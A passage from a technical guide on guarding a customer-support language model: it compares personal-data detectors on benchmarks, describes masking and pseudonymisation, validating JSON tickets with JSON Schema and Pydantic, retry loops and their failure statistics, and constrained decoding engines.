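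In another test, the word "marigold" stood for an account number that appeared much later in the text. The filter's recall fell as the gap between the word's introduction and the number grew. The filter also missed data in unusual formats, finding 67% of data with digits written as words and 63% of data with odd spacing.

### What an F1 of 96% means

OpenAI announced that Privacy Filter had an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset published by AI4Privacy, with 94% precision and 98% recall. These scores are calculated over tokens. When de Bourcy and colleagues scored whole spans, F1 was 92.6%.

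Most published comparisons use exact-span scoring, which counts a detection as correct only if it starts and ends at the same characters as the label. Suppose the label is "12 3rd St." and the filter marks "3rd St.". Token scoring counts two of the three words as correctly detected. Exact-span scoring counts one false positive, because the filter's span matches no label, and one false negative, because the label has no matching span.

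Exact-span scoring is useful for comparing software but doesn't measure privacy directly. If the label is "Ben Morgan", a filter that masks "Mr Ben Morgan" leaks nothing, yet it gets the same score as one that masks only "Ben" and leaves the surname visible. Scores by token and by span can also differ widely. On passwords and keys in program code, de Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 84% by token and 62% by span. A buyer should ask which one a vendor used, and should also count how many real values remain readable after masking.

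*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, August 2026) reports a broader test on 32 datasets in 14 languages, scored on exact spans. The table gives F1 for some of the English results and for AI4Privacy's six-language collection. Uppala prompted GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, to list the personal data in each text.

| Type of text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
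| AI4Privacy | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Financial | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| Medical | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
| Legal | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

Uppala's result on AI4Privacy's collection is lower than OpenAI's, even when scored by span. Uppala used a sample of 2,000 texts, and OpenAI had removed some labels it judged wrong, which may explain some of the gap.

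The customer support result matters most to the shop. On those texts, the filter had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.46, so it missed about one item in six, and more than half of its detections didn't match a label. On the medical texts, which are also synthetic, recall was 0.82 and precision was only 0.32.

The medical precision is low partly because the filter and the dataset define personal data differently. De Bourcy and colleagues point out that this dataset labels only data about the person asking the question. If a patient writes "my sister Anna has the same rash", masking "Anna" counts as a mistake. When they trained the filter further on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, its token-level F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.96, so it could evidently learn the dataset's rules.

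Uppala also found large differences between types of data. The average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses, 0.76 for phone numbers, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. The scores behind these averages vary a lot. For names, they range from 0.39 to 0.80 on the five collections with separate results.

The filter did worst on a general name-recognition test, scoring 0.04 for Persian, which uses Arabic script, and 0.03 for Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic. These scores may overstate how much personal data it misses in those scripts, because the test contains encyclopaedic text, where many of the people are probably public figures whom Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. Even in English, the filter scored only 0.40. On OpenAI's own synthetic texts, it scored 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian, but those texts resemble PII-Masking-300k in format, so they may be unusually easy. A shop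 with Ukrainian customers can't rely on either result and should label some of its own messages.

A few hundred labelled messages may also be enough to train a better detector. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual encoder, on labelled examples from each dataset. The trained model overtook Privacy Filter after about 100 examples on French, German and Spanish customer support, 500 on AI4Privacy's collection and 1,000 on the medical texts. The comparison somewhat favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala counted any overlap with a label as a match for XLM-RoBERTa but required exact spans from Privacy Filter. Uppala also didn't train Privacy Filter on the same examples.

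### A small detector and a problem with the labels

Hsu and Berlin's detector has 141 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Privacy Filter. It covers 12 kinds of identifier, including card, passport and phone numbers, but not names or postal addresses. One classifier predicts which kinds are present anywhere in the text, and another marks the tokens. The program keeps a marked span only if the first classifier also predicted that kind of identifier. In Hsu and Berlin's speed test, the detector took 20 milliseconds per text and Privacy Filter took 174.

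The detector's thresholds were chosen using 100,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. Each category's threshold is the lowest at which the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of conversations. Phone numbers appear in only 0.41% of these conversations, so even if the detector catches 90% of them, about one in five conversations flagged for phone numbers may not contain one.

At this limit, the detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with three larger models, including Privacy Filter. But Hsu and Berlin had replaced the benchmarks' labels with new ones, which a language model assigned from detailed written definitions. Under the original labels, their detector led in 9 comparisons. Under both sets of labels, Privacy Filter found more phone numbers than their detector in one benchmark and fewer in the other.

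The labels themselves were a serious problem. In a newer AI4Privacy collection, Hsu and Berlin compared the original labels for card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers with a second set. Of the texts that at least one set marked as containing a given type of number, between 59% and 86%, depending on the type, were marked only by the original labels. For example, only the original labels mark "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

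The scores depended heavily on the choice of labels. For the same output, the detector's recall on social security numbers was 92% under the new labels and 24% under the old ones. The new labels are sometimes wrong too. Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to judge a sample of the disputed cases in these five categories, and their judgments matched the new labels only about 70% of the time.

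Fitting a detector to a benchmark can also change its score a lot. *Surprise Masking* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark with 82 types of personal data, Privacy Filter scored 0.325 as supplied and 0.513 after the researchers tuned its threshold. A different model trained on the task scored 0.785. Before the shop compares products, it should decide whether it wants to mask the last four digits of a card, a courier's first name or a business's phone number, and label its test messages accordingly.

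### Highly sensitive data

None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers health, religion or politics. If a customer writes "I can't lift the kettle since my MS diagnosis", masking the customer's name leaves the diagnosis in the text, even though the diagnosis is more private than a phone number.

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a benchmark that includes such data. It contains 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. They class health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership and criminal records as highly sensitive, along with dates of birth. They tested five detectors on 1,000 of the records:

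| Detector | Recall on highly sensitive data | Recall on partial mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% | 2% |
| Privacy Filter | 57% | Not stated |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 84% |

Partial mentions include forms like "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. Presidio's rules mostly describe complete values, which is probably why it found so few of them.

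Privacy Filter's 57% is misleading because, as Vats and colleagues note, much of it comes from broad labels such as account numbers, and the filter still does poorly on categories such as religion. They also warn that a person's religion or illness may be plainer in generated text than in what real people write, so the two general-purpose models may do worse on real messages. Even people found it hard to agree on how sensitive an item was.

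Results on this benchmark also depend heavily on the scoring method. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.512 when any overlap with a label of the same type counted as a match, and 0.171 when spans had to match exactly. It clearly beat GLiNER, a recogniser that takes category names as input, under overlap scoring but scored lower than GLiNER under exact matching.

A general-purpose model given a written definition of health details is the more promising way for the shop to find them. The shop could run this slower check only on text it plans to keep, since a support agent may need to know about the diagnosis to recommend a lighter kettle.

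### Mask, replace, block or alert

Microsoft's documentation for Presidio describes several ways to change the text once a detector has found personal data. By default, Presidio replaces the value with its type, such as `<PHONE_NUMBER>`. It can also delete the value, encrypt it, or replace it with a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the value. Its masking option covers a chosen number of characters from either end, so a card number can become "************1111".

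Encryption is the only one of these methods that Microsoft's *Supporting new types of PII operators* describes how to reverse. Anyone with the key can recover the original. A hash has no key to reverse it, but it protects short numbers poorly because someone who knows the method can hash every possible phone number and look for a match.

A program can also insert realistic fake values, so that "Ben Morgan" becomes "David Kim". Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, compared placeholders with two kinds of fake value, using Privacy Filter as the detector each time. In all three versions, 24.9% of the real values remained in the text, because replacement can't protect a value that the detector missed.

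The choice of replacement affects how useful the text is afterwards. Sadani and Kumar trained name recognisers on different versions of the same documents and tested them on original text. The recogniser trained on the originals had an F1 of 0.960. The one trained on random fake values reached 0.656, and the one trained on placeholders scored zero because it had learned to find only placeholders. Fake values from a small language model sounded more natural than random ones but worked less well as training data in a smaller test. The language model used only ten different names for 274 mentions.

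Fake values have to be consistent within a document, or one customer will seem to be several people. Sadani and Kumar's program replaces each exact name with the same substitute throughout, but treats "John" and "John Smith" as two people. Fake values are also dangerous in replies to customers, because a made-up phone number looks genuine and may belong to somebody.

Blocking stops the whole text. It is the right action when a reply contains another customer's card number, since a masked version would still be about the wrong person. It makes no sense when a customer gives a phone number that the assistant has just asked for. With an alert, the text is left unchanged and staff are alerted to investigate. If replies keep quoting other people's addresses, the fault is probably in how the program retrieves records, which masking won't fix.

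A detector also has to get the category right if the action depends on it. Hsu and Berlin give the example of a company that blocks tax numbers but monitors phone numbers without blocking them. One of the larger models in their test labelled a German customer's card number as a phone number, so that company would have let the card number through.

### Input, output and logs

If the shop rents its model from another company, every message it sends to the model leaves its control. Before sending a message, the shop can replace personal data with numbered placeholders, keep the originals on its own computers, and restore them in the reply. The model can then write "We'll send the new kettle to ADDRESS_1" without receiving the address.

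Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested this method on synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries. The best existing tools left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the British documents and 61% of the Russian ones. Such high rates are possible even with good detectors, because the British documents contained about 26 values each. If a detector finds each value with probability $r$ and its mistakes are independent, the chance that something leaks from a document with $n$ values is

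$$1 - r^n$$

If a detector finds each piece of personal data with 97% probability, independently of the others, a document containing 26 of them has a 55% chance of leaking at least one. To keep leaks below 2% of such documents, the detector would have to find more than 99.9% of the personal data. At the same recall, a support message with one phone number is much less likely to leak personal data than a long contract.

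Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of the British documents, but the test documents came from the same generator that had guided its development. The tool restored at least 99% of placeholders in English answers. In Russian, it restored only 94.6% of names correctly, mainly because Russian surnames change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, and the tool got some of the endings wrong.

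Some data must stay in the input. The assistant can't look up an order if a filter has masked the order number, and Privacy Filter might well treat "A-20417" as an account number. The shop can use an exact rule to exempt anything that matches its order number format.

A customer may see their own address in a reply, but not anyone else's. A detector can find an address but can't determine whose it is, so the program can then compare it with the customer's record, which is an exact check. This check covers only the addresses that the detector finds, so the shop should also limit the records that the assistant can retrieve to those of the customer who is writing.

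Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a further check, because personal data can appear in the reasoning even if the answer omits it. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) studies this kind of leak and compares four lightweight detectors, ranging from fixed rules to a language model acting as judge. A product that shows or stores the reasoning should filter it like any other output.

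Logs are the easiest place to mask heavily. Nobody has to act on a customer's address in an error log, so a false positive does little harm and the shop can favour recall. The program has to mask text before logging it, including messages that another filter blocked. Privacy Filter's detailed output contains the original text and a list of every value it found, so a developer who saves that output for debugging also saves the customers' personal data.

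The shop's rules might be:

| Where | What the detector finds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to an outside model | Names, addresses, phone numbers | Replace with numbered placeholders and restore them in the reply |
| Customer's message | A card number | Mask all but the last four digits and ask the customer not to send card numbers |
| Assistant's reply | The customer's own details, or the shop's | Allow |
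| Assistant's reply | Anyone else's details | Block, and alert the developers |
| Logs | Any personal data | Replace with the category's name and keep no list of originals |

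## Checking JSON output against a schema

An output validator can check the support ticket in five layers before other software acts on it. The first layer checks the JSON's punctuation, and the last checks the ticket against the shop's order records. A ticket that passes one layer can still fail the next.

### The ticket's schema

Developers usually write schemas in a language called JSON Schema. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2020), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define most of the keywords that the shop needs:

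```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["reply", "category", "order_number", "refund_amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "reply": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 600},
    "category": {"enum": ["delivery", "damaged_item", "return", "billing", "other"]},
    "order_number": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]-[0-9]{5}$"},
    "refund_amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 200}
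  }
}
```

The `required` keyword lists the fields that a ticket must have, and `"additionalProperties": false` rejects any others. The `enum` keyword lists the permitted categories. The `pattern` keyword takes a regular expression, a compact notation for describing strings. The one here matches a capital letter, a hyphen and five digits.

The symbols `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the string. They are easy to forget, and JSON Schema does not add them automatically. Without them, the pattern would accept any string that contains a match, such as "A-204179" or "A-20417, I think".

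The keyword `format` can also mislead developers, because validators treat it as a note by default. A field marked `"format": "email"` will then accept any string. Even with enforcement switched on, validators test only whether the text looks like an email address, not whether the address exists.

### Five faulty tickets

The correct ticket for the cracked kettle has the category `damaged_item`, the order number A-20417 and a refund of 34.50. Each ticket below passes every check before the one it fails.

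The text has to parse as JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the official standard, does not allow leading zeros. If the model writes the refund as `034.50`, the parser rejects the whole ticket, even though a person would read the number correctly. A reply in two paragraphs can cause the same problem, because a line break inside a JSON string has to be written as `\n`.

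The fields and their types have to match the schema. `"refund_amount": "£34.50"` is valid JSON, but the value is a string and the schema requires a number. A ticket with no order number would also fail this check.

The values must fit the schema's limits and patterns. Suppose the model writes `"category": "damaged"` and `"order_number": "20417"`. Both values are strings, as required, but the category is not on the list and the order number is missing its letter.

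The fields have to agree with each other. The shop never pays refunds on tickets in the category `other`, so a ticket with that category and a refund of 34.50 is wrong, even though the schema permits each value separately. JSON Schema's conditional keywords could express this rule. But it has no keyword for comparing two numbers, for example to test that the refunds on two items add up to the stated total, so developers often write checks between fields in ordinary code.

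Finally, the values have to agree with outside records. If the model swaps two digits and writes A-20471, the ticket is well formed and consistent, but the customer has no such order. Checking the ticket against a schema cannot detect this error. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of a new standard, specifies that a validator's result may depend only on the schema and the input, and leaves checks against external data to other software.

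A ticket can also parse as JSON and still be ambiguous. Suppose the model writes `refund_amount` twice, first as 345.00 and then as 34.50. Bray warns that software handles repeated names unpredictably. Many programs keep only the last value, some report them all, and some reject the text. The validator might approve 34.50 while the payment system, which uses a different parser, pays 345.00. The shop can avoid this by generating new JSON from the validated values and sending that to the payment system instead of the model's text.

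### How Pydantic reports an error

Pydantic is a validation library for the programming language Python. The developer writes the fields and rules as a class:

```python
class Ticket(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")

    reply: str = Field(min_length=1, max_length=600)
    category: Literal["delivery", "damaged_item", "return", "billing", "other"]
    order_number: str = Field(pattern=r"^[A-Z]-[0-9]{5}$")
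    refund_amount: float = Field(ge=0, le=200)

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def check_ticket(self, info: ValidationInfo):
        if self.category == "other" and self.refund_amount > 0:
            raise ValueError("category 'other' requires a refund of 0")
        prices = info.context["prices"]
        if self.order_number not in prices:
            raise ValueError("this customer has no such order")
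        if self.refund_amount > prices[self.order_number]:
            raise ValueError("the refund exceeds the order value")
        return self
```

The top half repeats the schema. The function at the bottom compares the fields with each other and with the customer's orders. Pydantic's *Validators* explains that a function marked `after` runs once the fields have passed validation, and that the program can supply outside data as a "context". Here the context lists the customer's order numbers and what each order cost.

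Pydantic gives each error a type that other software can read. Using the names in Pydantic's *Validation Errors*, the five faulty tickets produce:

| Faulty ticket | Error type |
|---|---|
| `"refund_amount": 034.50` | `json_invalid` |
| `"refund_amount": "£34.50"` | `float_parsing` |
| `"category": "damaged"` and `"order_number": "20417"` | `literal_error` and `string_pattern_mismatch` |
| Category `other` with a refund of 34.50 | `value_error` |
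| Order number A-20471 | `value_error` |

According to Pydantic's *Error Handling*, an error report also contains the location of each error, a message for people and the rejected input. Pydantic checks all the fields before reporting, so the ticket with two bad values produces both errors at once:

```
2 validation errors for Ticket
category
  Input should be 'delivery', 'damaged_item', 'return', 'billing' or 'other'
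  [type=literal_error, input_value='damaged', input_type=str]
order_number
  String should match pattern '^[A-Z]-[0-9]{5}$'
  [type=string_pattern_mismatch, input_value='20417', input_type=str]
```

Pydantic's error report covers only the checks that ran. If the text doesn't parse as JSON, Pydantic can't check any fields, and if a field fails, Pydantic doesn't run the function that looks up the order. A ticket with an invalid category and a nonexistent order therefore produces an error about the category alone.

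Pydantic is more lenient than JSON Schema by default. It converts the string `"34.50"` into a number, whereas a JSON Schema validator would reject the string. It also ignores unexpected fields unless the developer forbids them, as the class above does. A team that uses both tools may therefore get different results for the same ticket.

Error reports can also leak personal data. When a field is missing, Pydantic's report includes the whole object as the rejected input, which for the shop is the complete reply to the customer. The program should mask personal data in these reports before logging them.

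### Returning the error to the model

Because the report names the field and the broken rule, a program can send it back to the model as an instruction. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gives the code of a typical retry loop, which works as follows:

1. The program puts the schema in the system prompt, asks for JSON only, and sends the request.
2. It passes the model's output to Pydantic. If the output is valid, the loop ends.
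3. If not, the program adds the rejected output and Pydantic's errors to the conversation and calls the model again.
4. It gives up after three retries, and what happens next depends on the product's policy for failed checks.

The retry prompt should include the original material. In Cohere's example of the doctor's note, the retry prompt leaves out the note, so the model could choose a permitted value but couldn't check where the rash was. Verma's loop keeps the whole conversation, so the model still has the question when it tries again.

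### What went wrong in 3,997 attempts

Verma ran this loop in August 2026 on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models answered general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA and questions about companies' finances from FinanceBench. In each run, the model listed the people, places and other things in a question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, with limits on length, lists of permitted values and a pattern for identifiers.

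The models made 3,997 attempts, including retries, and 1,126 of them (28.2%) failed validation. The average is misleading because a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the failures. Without it, the failure rate was 9.3%. The table gives each model's results on the original schemas:

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence |
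| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Returned the schema |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Broke the identifier pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Broke the identifier pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Broke the identifier pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Broke the identifier pattern |

A code fence is a pair of lines, each with three backticks, placed before and after a piece of code. Chat software uses the fence to display the code in a box, but a JSON parser rejects the backticks. Fences caused 681 of the failures (60.5%), although the prompt forbade them. Haiku 4.5 wrote 640 of the fenced outputs and Sonnet 5 wrote 41. The other seven models wrote none, so this result may not apply to the model a developer is using.

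Of the other failures, 263 exceeded a length limit, 126 didn't match a required pattern and 38 returned the schema instead of an answer. Most of the remaining 18 had prose before the JSON or a value that wasn't on the permitted list.

GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates but for different reasons. A developer who recorded only the failure rate might try the same fix on all three. Removing code fences would help none of them, and raising the length limits would mainly help Sonnet 4.6.

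Returning the schema is a known problem in small models too. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, found that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters failed mainly because they formatted their output incorrectly, not because they misread the document. Some copied the schema word for word, and others put correct values inside a copy of it. One model with 2 billion parameters was 91.5% accurate on the documents where it got the format right.

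Verma's schemas were fairly simple. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,695 outputs collected from users of a tool that extracts data from web pages. GPT-4o mini wrote most of them. Overall, 96.5% of the outputs matched their schemas, but the rate was much lower for complicated schemas. It fell from 98% to 20% when fields were nested seven or more levels deep, and to about 65% when a schema had 200 or more fields. The shop's ticket has four fields and no nesting, so format errors should be rare with a good model.

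### What the retries repaired

Of Verma's 973 runs, 948 completed all three steps. Retries produced valid output for 679 of the 704 steps that failed at first. Haiku 4.5 made an average of 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with the three it would have needed without any failures.

Every retry included the validation error, so the study doesn't establish how much the error messages helped. Some outputs might have passed on another attempt without them.

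Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 incomplete runs. The other was from GPT-4o mini, which kept breaking an identifier pattern even though every retry message named the pattern. This was the only rule missing from Verma's initial prompt. One run is weak evidence that the omission mattered, but stating every rule in the prompt takes little effort. The shop should include its rule about refunds in the category `other`, because a model can't learn that rule from the schema above.

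### How a code fence hides other errors

A program can remove the fence with a line or two of code. When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced outputs and validated them again, only 48% passed. The other 354 also broke the schema, and 327 of those had text that was too long.

The retry messages had not mentioned these errors. Suppose the shop's model writes a reply of 700 characters and puts a code fence around the ticket:

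1. The parser stops at the first backtick. Pydantic reports invalid JSON and never measures the reply.
2. The retry message mentions only the invalid JSON. The model may remove the fence and leave the reply at 700 characters.
3. Pydantic can now read the ticket and reports that the reply is too long.
4. The next retry message finally mentions the limit, but the model has already used up one of its three retries.

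This happened repeatedly with Haiku 4.5. All 475 of its first attempts had a fence. On the second attempt, 240 passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, every failure was a length violation.

The 24 steps that used up all their retries also ended with text that was too long, in a field that had been too long from the start. In 23 of them, the first two retry messages reported only invalid JSON, so the model received the length error just once before its last attempt.

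Verma recommends removing fences, validating what is inside and recording any errors that remain. Verma also recommends building the retry message from this second validation, so that the model receives the length limit immediately. This is the only one of Verma's four recommendations that the study did not test. Following it would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages, but nobody knows how many more outputs would have passed. Haiku 4.5 sometimes failed to shorten a text even when the message included the limit.

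Hidden errors can also make a better prompt look worse. Verma gave Haiku 4.5 a prompt with examples of correct and incorrect formatting, and compared the results with those of the original prompt on HotpotQA:

| Share of all attempts | Original prompt | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 49.0% | 25.0% |
| Reported as too long | 14.4% | 22.7% |
| Too long, including text inside fences | 37.8% | 36.9% |

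About the same share of outputs was too long with either prompt, but fewer of them were inside a fence when the prompt included examples. A developer who looked only at the reported errors might therefore wrongly conclude that the examples made the model write longer texts. Verma ran the two prompts at different times and on different numbers of questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the examples reduced the number of fences. Verma recommends reporting the number of failures of each type for each model, including those inside fences.

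### When a correct answer breaks the rule

In one of Verma's runs, a GPT-5.6 model had to write an identifier for something whose name was a street address. It returned `888_7th_avenue`, a faithful version of the name, but the validator rejected it because identifiers must start with a lower-case letter to match the pattern `^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$`.

The model could have written `building_888_7th_avenue`, which passes. But the prompt gave no rule for adapting a name that begins with a number, and another model might reasonably have written `avenue_7th_888`. Both names would pass validation, but programs that rely on matching identifiers would fail to connect them. The developer should allow identifiers to begin with a digit or specify how to convert names that do.

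Verma tried a looser pattern with two GPT-5.6 models. The number of identifiers rejected for starting with a digit fell from four to zero, but identifiers of more than 31 characters still failed because the new pattern kept the old length limit. Pydantic reports both problems as a pattern mismatch, so developers can't tell from the error type which part of the rule to change. Verma therefore recommends putting length limits in a separate rule.

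The same recommendation includes measuring real outputs before setting the limits. Sonnet 4.6 often went slightly over, for example writing 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. When Verma raised the limits and revalidated the same 178 stored outputs, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. If a limit can't be raised, for example because the text has to fit in a box on a screen, the developer has to get the model to write less.

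Retries make a bad rule more dangerous because the model may change a correct value to satisfy it. Suppose the shop starts selling through an online marketplace whose order numbers look like MK-30551. The model copies one correctly, the validator rejects it, and the retry message specifies a single letter, a hyphen and five digits. The model may then return K-30551, which fits the format but is the wrong order. A schema alone would accept this, though the check against the customer's orders would catch it. If the same error keeps recurring, the developer should read some of the rejected outputs before concluding that the model is at fault.

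### What a valid ticket can still get wrong

If a ticket passes the schema check, the shop's software can read its fields and each value follows the schema's rules. If it also passes the check against the records, the customer has an order with that number. The model may still have put the wrong information in a field.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models texts, questions and schemas, and compared every value in the output with the correct one. Across their tests, 99.3% of GPT-5.4's outputs passed the schema, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right. No model got more than 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, or more than 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which were much longer.

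Some of these mismatches would do no harm, because the scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American", and so did correct items in the wrong order. Others were real errors. In one, a model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". A schema check would not catch this error, because the schema required a string and both versions are strings.

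Valid outputs can also disagree. Brach and colleagues had a second model redo some of the web extractions and kept only the outputs that matched the schema. The structure stayed mostly the same, but 74.4% of the values in shared fields changed. Some changes may only be differences in wording, but a schema check can't show which version is correct.

The following ticket passes all five layers:

```json
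{
  "reply": "Only an idiot would crack a kettle and then ask for money.",
  "category": "damaged_item",
  "order_number": "A-20417",
  "refund_amount": 3.45
}
```

The customer is owed 34.50, but the model misplaced the decimal point and wrote 3.45. No rule rejects this amount, because it is between 0 and 200 and less than the price of the kettle. If the shop always refunds the full price of damaged items, it can remove the field from the model's output and have the program copy the amount from the order record. The model still has to write the reply, so the shop needs a content filter to catch the insult.

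## Enforcing the format while the model writes

A retry loop repairs a faulty ticket after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents many of the same faults by blocking every token that would break the format, so the model can't add a code fence or put a price in quotation marks. It doesn't guarantee that the fields contain the right information, and researchers disagree about whether it makes the contents worse.

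### One token at a time

Developers call the software that does the blocking an engine. It runs alongside the model and works as follows:

1. Before the model starts, the engine compiles the schema into a grammar or a state machine, which records what can come next at each point in a valid ticket.
2. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The engine finds the tokens that could lead to a valid ticket and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
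4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The program picks a token at random according to the new probabilities, the engine updates its position in the grammar, and the process repeats. The engine blocks the token that ends the reply until the ticket is complete.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for steps 3 and 4. In slightly simpler notation, it is

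$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,m(v)}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_u p(u)\,m(u)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, $m(v)$ is 1 if the format allows the token and 0 if it doesn't, and $q(v)$ is the new probability. The sum $\alpha$, which the paper calls the feasible mass, is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens.

Suppose the model has written the kettle ticket as far as `"category": "`, and four tokens share all the probability:

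| Token | Model's probability | Could start a valid category? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `damaged` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.77 |
| `broken` | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| `return` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.23 |
| `faulty` | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The feasible mass is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, so the engine divides both permitted probabilities by 0.65.

If the program picks `damaged`, the model might next give a probability of 0.80 to a closing quotation mark and 0.20 to `_item`. The quotation mark would complete the category as "damaged", which is not on the shop's list, so the engine blocks it and `_item` follows with certainty. Over the two steps, the probability of `damaged_item` rises from 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 to 0.77.

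Enforcing the format one token at a time can cut text off at a length limit. Once the reply to the customer reaches 600 characters, the engine blocks everything except the closing quotation mark. The ticket then satisfies the schema, but the reply may stop in the middle of a word. A validator would have rejected a longer reply, and the model could then have tried to shorten it.

### Outlines and XGrammar

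Outlines and XGrammar are two widely used open-source engines. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes how Outlines turns the schema into a regular expression and then into a finite-state machine. A finite-state machine can handle the shop's ticket, but not data that can nest without limit, such as comments that contain replies to replies.

XGrammar uses a grammar with a stack, a running record of which brackets and fields are still open, so it can follow nesting of any depth. Checking tokens quickly is difficult because a model's vocabulary may have 128,000 of them and the engine can't prepare for every possible stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) found that most tokens can be checked without the full stack. Inside a string, for example, `kettle` is valid whatever surrounds the string. But a token such as `"}` closes both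 a string and an object, so its validity depends on what is open.

XGrammar checks most tokens in advance. For Llama 3.1 and ordinary JSON, only 1,134 tokens needed the full stack, and further analysis of the grammar cut this to 120. XGrammar does the remaining work while the graphics processor runs the model.

Chavan measured both engines on 14 schemas with five small models:

| | Outlines | XGrammar |
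|---|---|---|
| Time to compile a schema | 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, 19.5 at worst | 4 to 8 milliseconds |
| Slowdown while writing | 9% to 13% on four models | 1.6% to 3.7% on four models |

The shop can compile its one fixed schema before the first customer arrives, so even 19.5 seconds would do no harm. Compile time matters more for agents, whose tools can change from one request to the next. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested grammars for tool calls that XGrammar took over 1,000 milliseconds to compile. The new version took about 10 milliseconds. It reuses the parts that different requests share, and leaves some of the work until the model reaches the relevant part of the grammar. It also lets the model write free text until a tool call starts, and then constrains only the call.

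An engine can also save time when the format allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, because it can insert that text without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured this saving in the Guidance engine, which needed 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the unconstrained model.

Engines do not enforce every rule a schema can contain. Geng and colleagues ran four of them on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. XGrammar let some invalid data through in 38 groups and Guidance in one, but XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 groups, compared with 25 for Guidance and 42 for Outlines. The engines have changed since that test in January 2025, but developers still shouldn't assume that an engine enforces every rule in a schema just because it accepts the schema without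 an error.

### The providers' structured-output modes

A business that rents its model usually can't install an engine, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer structured-output modes that do the same job on their servers. OpenAI promises that replies will match the developer's schema unless the model refuses or runs out of tokens. Its older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, so a ticket could still lack an order number. With some models, the first request to use a new schema takes longer because the service has to process the schema.

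Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI's guide includes a recursive schema, in which an element of a web page can contain more elements of the same kind. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited recursive schemas and rejected those above a certain complexity, while Google warned that it might reject very large or deeply nested ones. Providers revise these limits, so a developer should look up every keyword in the current documentation.

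Testing is safer still. The shop could tell the model to write a refund of 500 and the order number "12", and send that request a few dozen times. If either value comes back, the provider isn't enforcing the matching rule, which is `maximum` for the refund and `pattern` for the order number.

Ferguson and colleagues tested the three providers' modes on 35 PDF documents with five schemas. Six models extracted the data twice, once with the schema in the prompt and once in structured-output mode. The table shows how many outputs were valid:

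| Documents | Schema in the prompt | Structured-output mode |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés (31 fields) | 26 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Companies' financial filings (369 fields) | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| The other three kinds | 81 of 126 | 77 of 126 |
| Total | 107 of 210 | 77 of 210 |

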